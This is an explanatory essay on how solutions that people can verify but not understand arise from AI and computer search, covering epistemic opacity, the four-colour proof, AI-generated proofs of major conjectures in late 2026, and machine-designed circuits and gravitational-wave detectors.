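# Solutions beyond human understanding: how superintelligent problem-solving could disrupt industry and society

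## What does it mean for a solution to be beyond human understanding?

An *opaque solution* is an answer, proof, design or program that people can use or check although no one can explain why it works. Brakes and bank cards are not opaque in this sense, because engineers can explain them even though most people cannot. Computers have produced opaque solutions since at least the 1970s. AI systems that solve problems better than people do could produce them in large numbers, in fields where others will want to use them immediately.

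*Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance across nearly all intellectual work. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and Marcus still takes that as the core of the idea in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good added that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), distinguishes a weakly superhuman mind, which is like a human one but faster, from a strongly superhuman mind, which differs in kind. People with enough time could presumably retrace the work of a faster mind, but it is much less clear that they could retrace the work of one that differs in kind.

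As of late November 2026, well-informed people disagree about how close existing systems come. In the summer, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both claimed that the "singularity", the point where people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement, had arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* contrasts their claims with the view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sees the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself but notes that current systems do not keep learning. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligence could come as early as 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that an AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year, which is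 a somewhat lower bar than the definition above. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts this forecast because the evidence behind it concerns the automation of AI research, and progress in other fields may depend on data that faster AI research does not supply.

A system that is better than people at only one kind of problem can give answers in that field that people cannot follow, so opaque solutions could appear before that dispute is settled.

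### Opaque machines and opaque answers

The term "opaque solution" covers only cases where nobody can follow what an AI system produces. People often use one name for both this complaint and a different one, that nobody knows how a model works inside. A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and researchers can explain only a little of what those numbers do.

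Understanding an AI system is different from understanding its solutions. A network that nobody understands may produce a three-line proof that any mathematics student can read, while a program whose developers understand every line may produce a result they cannot follow. Research into how models work internally might help with opaque answers if a model contains a usable explanation that is missing from its output. But even a complete understanding of the network would not make a million-step proof any shorter.

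Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. The process is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Both definitions depend on the person. Mathematicians, for example, may disagree about whether a step in a proof is a necessary part of the justification or too trivial to mention. Humphreys considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. People then have to judge methods that go beyond their own abilities,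 which he calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

The words "in practice" matter there because the steps of a simulation are mostly simple arithmetic that a person could do, but there are too many of them. Humphreys also grants that if mathematicians found exact formulas for what a simulation now works out numerically, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. So even his essential opacity depends on the method used to reach an answer, and a different method of reaching the same answer might be clear.

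Later philosophers have revised this scheme. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and *Opacity thought through* defines a method as opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts following Humphreys attribute opacity to a person's lack of skill or kind of mind, when some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources.

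For judging what machines produce, three grades will do:

- *Not yet understood*: nobody has worked through it. A chess engine plays a move that looks like a blunder, and after an afternoon at the board a grandmaster sees the point.
- *Too long to survey*: no one person can hold it all in mind, although people may be able to follow any given part. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem is the classic case.
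- *Incomprehensible in principle*: no human could grasp it even with help. There is no agreed example, so the usual illustration is an animal. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

Whether any solution belongs in the last grade is an open question. The grades describe what people understand at a given date, so a solution can move from one grade to another as people study it. On the day a machine delivers an answer, nobody has read it, and the three cases look the same. Anyone who must decide that day whether to use the answer may not know which case it is.

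### The four-colour theorem

Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. (Countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour.) Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England (Thomas, *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*). The problem stayed open until Appel and Haken solved it with a computer in 1976.

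*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) describes how Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of local arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in any smallest five-colour map. They then showed that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest, so no such map exists. Alfred Kempe had tried this strategy in 1879 with four cases, but his proof failed. Appel and Haken, working with John Koch, needed more than a thousand cases, too many for anyone to realistically work through without a computer.

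Appel remembered an early talk at which people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew the most radical conclusion, that the concept of proof would have to change. According to Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, he started from three traditional features of a proof: it is convincing, people can survey it, and it can be written out formally. The four-colour proof has the first and third, but no one could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians therefore have to trust that the computer ran properly, and their grounds for this are empirical, like a scientist's for trusting an instrument. Tymoczko inferred that this was the first theorem people knew through something like an experiment.

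Other philosophers resisted Tymoczko's argument. Paul Teller answered that it confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student who cannot follow a great mathematician's argument has no reason to think it is a new kind of proof, and the same is true of an argument that no mathematician can follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the calculation was partly empirical but saw nothing new in that, since calculation by hand is too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the grounds were partly empirical, and added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that mathematics already requires trust in tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, so trusting some software as well is not a large further step.

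The critics seem to have the better case on whether the theorem counts as proved, and it became stronger when Georges Gonthier rewrote the whole argument in a formal language so that a computer could check every step. But Tymoczko used "survey" in two senses, and one of them survives the criticism. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps together are enough. Unaided people can't check every step of the four-colour proof, but they can largely grasp why the steps are enough, since the strategy fits in a paragraph. With a proof from a superhuman system, people might be able to inspect every line yet be unable to state any overall idea. That would be a deeper loss of understanding than in the four-colour case, even if the result were more certain.

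Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem caused controversy among mathematicians at the time. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston interpreted the controversy as a desire to understand the proof, and thought it had little to do with doubt about the theorem. More than twenty years later, Thomas still described the result as "not yet fully understood".

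### Finding an answer and checking it

People can be sure of an answer they do not understand because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. For example, someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 could try dividing it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and would fail twenty-two times before reaching 83, which divides it exactly. Someone who receives the answer "83 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but ordinary computers using standard methods would take longer than anyone could wait to recover those primes from the product.

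Computer scientists study the difference between finding a solution and checking one using two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Most computer scientists expect that NP contains problems that are not in P. If so, there are problems for which no method can find a solution as quickly as a computer can check one.

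*Verification* means establishing that a solution meets a stated requirement, with or without understanding why. Checking 83 × 97 takes one line of arithmetic. But people have to test a new alloy or drug, and the tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

Mathematics is better placed because formal proof checking works for almost any argument. Someone first rewrites the argument in a language such as Lean, which is called *formalisation*, and a computer then confirms that every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The guarantee covers only the statement exactly as written, which may differ from what people wanted or believed they had checked. This difference is called the *specification gap*.

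### Predicting something smarter

Before a solution exists, there is nothing to check, and the question is what anyone can predict about the work of a much better problem-solver. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine a world with such minds felt "an opaque wall across the future". The same difficulty arises in chess. Anyone who could predict every move an engine would make could play those moves and be as strong as the engine, so a weaker player cannot predict them all.

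The weaker player still knows that the engine will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a strange city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because they believe the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads. An opponent who picked moves at random would be just as hard to predict move by move, but a strange move from that opponent would be good for the weaker player, whereas one from a champion usually means trouble.

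One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing remarkable about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can easily predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The objection is fair, and it helps show that the forecast rests on evidence that a system reliably reaches its target, such as a long record of games won. It also shows that the forecast covers little beyond the target, since you can't predict the gas bill from the thermostat's setting alone.

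We can expect a superhuman system's solution to achieve its goal without knowing what side effects it will have. This hardly matters in chess, because winning is nearly all that anyone cares about and the pieces cannot hurt a bystander. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Outside games, the limits on what a solution can affect are less firm. Suppose that someone asks a superhuman system for a cheap catalyst that removes carbon dioxide from the air. It would be reasonable to expect the catalyst to work, but we could not infer from that how it would affect a river it washed into, or the firms that sell the older method.

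The side effects are also not necessarily unknowable or bad. Unlike an engine's next move, a catalyst can be examined once people have it. They can test it, keep it inside a closed plant, and rule out side effects that physics forbids. They can also make avoiding side effects part of the request, but only for the side effects they think of.

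## What happened when AI produced proofs faster than mathematicians could read them?

Between September and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Computers checked several within hours or days. Mathematicians trying to read the proofs took much longer, and many results arrived before anyone understood the first.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

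The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as perfectly smooth rather than as a collection of molecules. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wondered whether this idealisation could break down. In the equations, could a fluid that starts out moving smoothly speed up without limit within a finite time? Mathematicians call this a singularity, or "blowup". Friction within the fluid tends to smooth out its motion, so it was far from obvious that a blowup could happen. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

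On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a blowup, a solution in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms and spirals inward, getting thinner and faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. Several terms in the equations become enormous near the vortex, and they must cancel almost exactly for the remaining force to be smooth. Real fluids cannot reach infinite speed, so the result has no immediate practical use.

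Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions and combined them into one that blows up. Each solution needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough for the prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year extending this work with help from several AI models. In August they found a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

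OpenAI's effort took less than a week. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set their new model to work on all the open ones. They ran it as groups of agents, copies of the model that could run code and message each other. Some groups tried to prove that a blowup is impossible and others tried to find one. After nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first launch. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean and checking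 it.

OpenAI said only that the cost was in the "millions of dollars". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated $6–10 million by multiplying the number of tokens by the per-token price of OpenAI's best public model. The internal model may cost more or less to run.

Mathematicians received a 166-page paper and the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code ran as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. (A team at Cambridge later found that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, although it probably still proves the theorem.)

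But few people learned anything from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano said, "The paper is not written for humans," and complained that it does not distinguish the important steps from the routine ones or explain how one idea leads to another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster had hoped that understanding the equations more deeply would give mathematicians new tools for studying complicated flows, and perhaps better models of turbulence, but knowing only that a blowup exists doesn't provide those tools.

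There was also a dispute over credit. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned which approach he and Alpöge were taking, and that it offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He also asked whether their private work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. OpenAI denied using their prompts or proofs but said that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said the company's Euler proof used totally different methods from theirs. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

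The public evidence doesn't settle who influenced whom, and the sources of a model's ideas are hard to trace. Whatever happened, mathematicians now know that a company selling them research tools can use far more computing power to race them to a result. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Axios expects more disputes over what AI companies know about their customers' work.

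### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, all written by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the results it chose to publish into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

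About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the others, readers had only the model's written argument. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI said its own audit had found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

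Hardly anyone had read the papers, so the three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of how many are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Readers who did look had mixed experiences:

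- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been through Lean, as he told New Scientist in remarks that Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) repeats.
- Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin", she wrote in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).
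- Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other mathematicians.

Bad writing matters more when no machine has checked the proof, because a confused reader can't tell whether a step is badly explained or false. If Lean has verified the proof, the reader can at least assume that a correct argument exists. Alex Townsend of Cornell said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

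### Kakeya and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One was a proof of a conjecture about how waves behave, which in turn implies the Kakeya conjecture. That conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning an infinitely thin needle around while sweeping out as little area as possible. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI said its proof covers any number of dimensions. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard some computing problems are. OpenAI published both so that experts could start working out what they mean.

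The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians have never given it a rigorous foundation. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object without simplifying approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part, existence.

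This 1,147-page proof was not public at first. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked that the statement in the code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. After more criticism, they released the manuscript too, about a month after the announcement.

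Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks OpenAI exaggerated the result. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence" proofs, which show that a sequence of approximations has a limit but not that the limit has the properties physicists need. Woit argues that OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense, and that its claim to have solved part of the Millennium problem is therefore misleading. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

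Woit and Witten could both be right, since a proof can be an important step and still fall short of the prize. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how much the theorem achieves.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important points where a particular function equals zero all lie on a single line. If they do, there is a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates.

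Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of a conventional paper. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed that the files ran, that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. The non-profit that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

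Alpöge directed the early stages of the search, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he does not yet understand all the arguments. Within a day, then, specialists had strong grounds for believing the proof, even though Alpöge, who released it, could not fully explain it.

A human proof made public a few hours after Alpöge's announcement had a slower reception. Alessandro Masullo had written the 900-page draft without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford released it. The draft was incomplete, and people soon found possible problems in it with the help of AI, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Nobody can rely on the proof until mathematicians have resolved those problems and read the rest.

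Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic published a 70-page paper with Claude as its author. It concerns a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, usually written VP ≠ VNP. Take a two-by-two grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below. Its *determinant* is *ad* − *bc*, and its *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both become sums of many more products, with over six billion terms for a 13-by-13 grid. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant, but nobody has found one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that there isn't one, meaning that for any method using only additions and multiplications, the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The conjecture is related to P versus NP, but proving it does not settle that problem.

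OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later, using a partly different approach. Both companies supplied Lean code, and three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). "No human mathematician has checked the proof," Anthropic wrote in its documentation, as quoted by NDTV. It also warned of a possible specification gap between the Lean files and the paper.

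The next day OpenAI posted nine more papers. They included a claim to have found the theoretical limit on how quickly computers can multiply large grids of numbers.

### Where each result stands

Mathematicians normally accept a major theorem after experts have read the proof and can explain it to one another. Several of these results have passed a machine check, but experts have not yet read the proofs. The table shows the status of these results in late November 2026.

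| Result | Machine check | Reading by experts | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Passed | Under way since September | Widely accepted as correct, not yet understood |
| The 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results formalised | Patchy | Varies by paper; three withdrawn |
| Kakeya | None mentioned in press reports | Open to experts since October | Claimed |
| Yang–Mills existence | Passed | Committee satisfied, without claiming full understanding | Machine-checked; its importance is disputed |
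| Riemann hypothesis | Passed, with several checkers | Just begun | Machine-checked, not yet understood |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's passed, with three checkers | No full expert review on record | Machine-checked |

The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prizes only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

### Effects on the profession

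Mathematicians have long built careers by being the first to prove things. A doctoral student may spend years learning a field and choosing a problem, then apply for jobs with partial results and a plan for the rest. If a company publishes the answer first, the application loses much of its value.

Buckmaster said the October release had upended the world of many early-career mathematicians and wiped out whole research programmes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Some feared they had unknowingly contributed to the results by using AI tools. He thought they might now avoid advanced tools and talk less about their work. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University worries that mathematicians in general will become more secretive, in a field that depends on sharing unfinished ideas. These accounts from well-placed people show that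 the fear is real, but not how many projects or jobs have been lost because of the releases.

Terence Tao of UCLA wrote that the AI results were generating "many fewer seminars, workshops, collaborations" than traditional breakthroughs do. One likely reason is that the mathematician behind a human breakthrough can give lectures, answer questions and say which approaches failed. OpenAI's October papers came from a model that outsiders could not use.

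The work of checking and explaining has therefore fallen largely to people who did not produce the proofs. If an expert took one week to read each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about fourteen years. Mathematicians could probably manage that once by dividing the work among hundreds of people, but they would struggle to do it every month. OpenAI has promised money for workshops and conferences. The Association for Human Mathematics, a campaign group, has asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

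Other mathematicians have started to discuss changing what the profession rewards. Thirty-two of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22–23 October. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that the field stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. They want departments to give credit for:

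- turning a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics;
- independent proofs and real partial progress, even when an AI system has since covered the same ground;
- good questions and conjectures, and work on formalisation.

They also suggest that departments consider accepting research statements that do not mention future plans. Such statements are a standard part of job applications, so the suggestion indicates how uncertain planning has become. They insist that authors remain responsible for what they publish, even if a machine has checked it.

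These changes would protect people whose theorems an AI system proves first and give others a reason to explain the proofs, but they would not give anyone more time to do so. The group acknowledges that many of its proposals may increase the burden on academic staff for a while.

### The case for optimism

Many mathematicians also see large gains. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, was "thrilled" that someone had solved it. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the October release began a new era for mathematics. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called the progress on VP versus VNP unprecedented, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

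The speed-up in formalisation could matter as much as any single theorem. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours. He supposes that a page of research takes twenty times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. Even without the assumed factor of twenty, the job would have taken one person more than three years of full-time work. Faster formalisation would also help with human proofs, which often wait a long time for a referee.

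There is also good reason to think that people will come to understand at least some of these proofs. Much of the criticism is about the writing. Buckmaster called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "terribly written", which is different from saying its ideas are beyond him. In his own work, the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him had been the "most horrendous" he had ever read, yet after a few weeks of effort he felt that the introduction to their rushed paper at least contained all the key ideas.

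Some of the famous results also build on human work that specialists already know. The Navier–Stokes proof uses the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Even the Riemann proof may be much simpler than it first appeared. According to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, one team has compressed it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. That is still far too long to read casually, but it suggests that most of the original was padding.

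So the evidence fits "not yet understood" better than "incomprehensible in principle". The Riemann proof was too long to survey in the form Alpöge released, but rewriting may fix that if people have time to do it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their Euler proof readable, but they published early because they heard that OpenAI was about to announce its own result.

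## Do unexplained machine designs already work in engineering and medicine?

Engineers can measure how well a design performs, and doctors can see whether a drug helps patients, without anyone knowing why it works. People have long relied on such tests, often successfully. But some machine-made designs have failed under conditions that differed from those of the test.

### A circuit that evolved on a chip

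In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer design an electronic circuit by trial and error. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible with the parts available. Engineers would normally time the input against a clock, but *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit with no clock and no parts outside the chip. It had only 100 small cells, each reacting in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long.

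Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. A computer started with fifty random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts of two different tones. It scored each circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones, mostly by combining good strings and flipping about three bits in each.

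None of the first fifty circuits could do the task. The best one output a constant 5 volts. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no errors that Thompson could see. The run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by holding their outputs constant and checking whether performance got worse. It needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing the output of one such cell still caused severe errors. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which. The chip's designers had meant the cells to perform digital logic, but the scoring did not favour logic, so the search could use any behaviour of the silicon that improved the score.

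The resulting circuit was sensitive to temperature. During the search, the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. He also worried that the circuit might depend on quirks of one piece of silicon, so he moved it to another part of the same chip, where its score dropped by about 7%. Another of the final fifty circuits worked almost perfectly there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

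Thompson was not surprised that the circuit failed when the temperature changed, because it could only keep time using properties such as electrical resistance, which vary with temperature. He could predict this failure without being able to explain how the circuit worked. To get a sturdier circuit, he proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages.

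### Hardware for radio waves

Engineers now use neural networks to design hardware for radio waves. In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton presented radio-frequency chips designed by deep learning. Others apply similar methods to metasurfaces, thin patterned sheets that filter, absorb or redirect waves. *Cross‐scale Material‐Structure Synergy for 2D Metamaterials* describes two approaches. Engineers can train a network to predict a pattern's behaviour in milliseconds, without a slow simulation, and then use it to search through many patterns. Or they can train a network to directly generate a pattern that should produce the behaviour they want.

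*Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* uses the first approach and describes three of the resulting designs that were built: a filter, a surface with active components and an absorber. The goal for each was to beat the best published figures. The search produced a filter with a bandwidth of 54%, meaning that it lets through a range of frequencies about half as wide as its centre frequency.

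These designs are only mildly opaque. The physics of radio waves is well known, so engineers can simulate a finished pattern and then measure the real object. They may not know why one pattern works better than another, which could make a design hard to adapt by hand if the requirements change. But a filter has a narrow job, and its maker can measure nearly everything that matters about it before selling it.

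### Detectors for gravitational waves

A gravitational wave stretches space slightly in one direction while squeezing it in another. LIGO, an observatory in the United States, detects these waves by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms at right angles and comparing the light that returns. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a computer search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors.

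Ten optical parts allow more than 100 million arrangements, too many to examine one by one. The researchers instead used a grid of cells, each containing a beamsplitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides a beam in two) surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so a computer could turn the same grid into many different detectors by adjusting numbers such as how much light each mirror transmits. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 numbers to adjust.

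A program called Urania adjusted these numbers from thousands of starting points, kept the improvements and removed parts that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The researchers compared the resulting designs with Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. They first tuned Voyager's settings for each target, so that a design would need a better layout to beat it. More than fifty designs beat the tuned Voyager.

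| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detection | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The average gains were smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for neutron stars. Even so, a detector with four times the range covers more than sixty times the volume of space. Krenn and colleagues estimate that the best neutron-star design could detect about 69 times as many events.

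All these gains come from simulations. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* notes that a few designs could become upgrades to existing observatories, but only after successful testing. The search also found weaknesses in the simulation. Urania judged each detector at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, it produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. (Thompson had run into something similar. Before he corrected his scoring, it rewarded useless circuits that just connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them.)

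A more serious problem was thermal noise, the tiny jiggling of a mirror's coating due to heat, which the main search had left out. When the researchers calculated it for their simplified designs, it was "unacceptably high" in those with short cavities between mirrors. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose detector would still need better mirror coatings to give its full benefit.

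Krenn and colleagues explained several of the designs. LIGO splits one laser beam at the corner where its arms meet, but most of the machine's designs they examined send light into the arms from the sides. The general-purpose detector does this with two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The detector's design partly resembles a scheme physicists had already proposed. In the supernova detector, light pushes on 10-gram mirrors in a way that makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. This extends a known technique called an optical spring.

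The neutron-star detector was the least intuitive of the three designs the researchers describe in detail. To make it simpler, they accepted a version half as sensitive as the one Urania had found. People can explain this simpler version, but anyone who wanted the full sensitivity would have to build a design that is less well understood.

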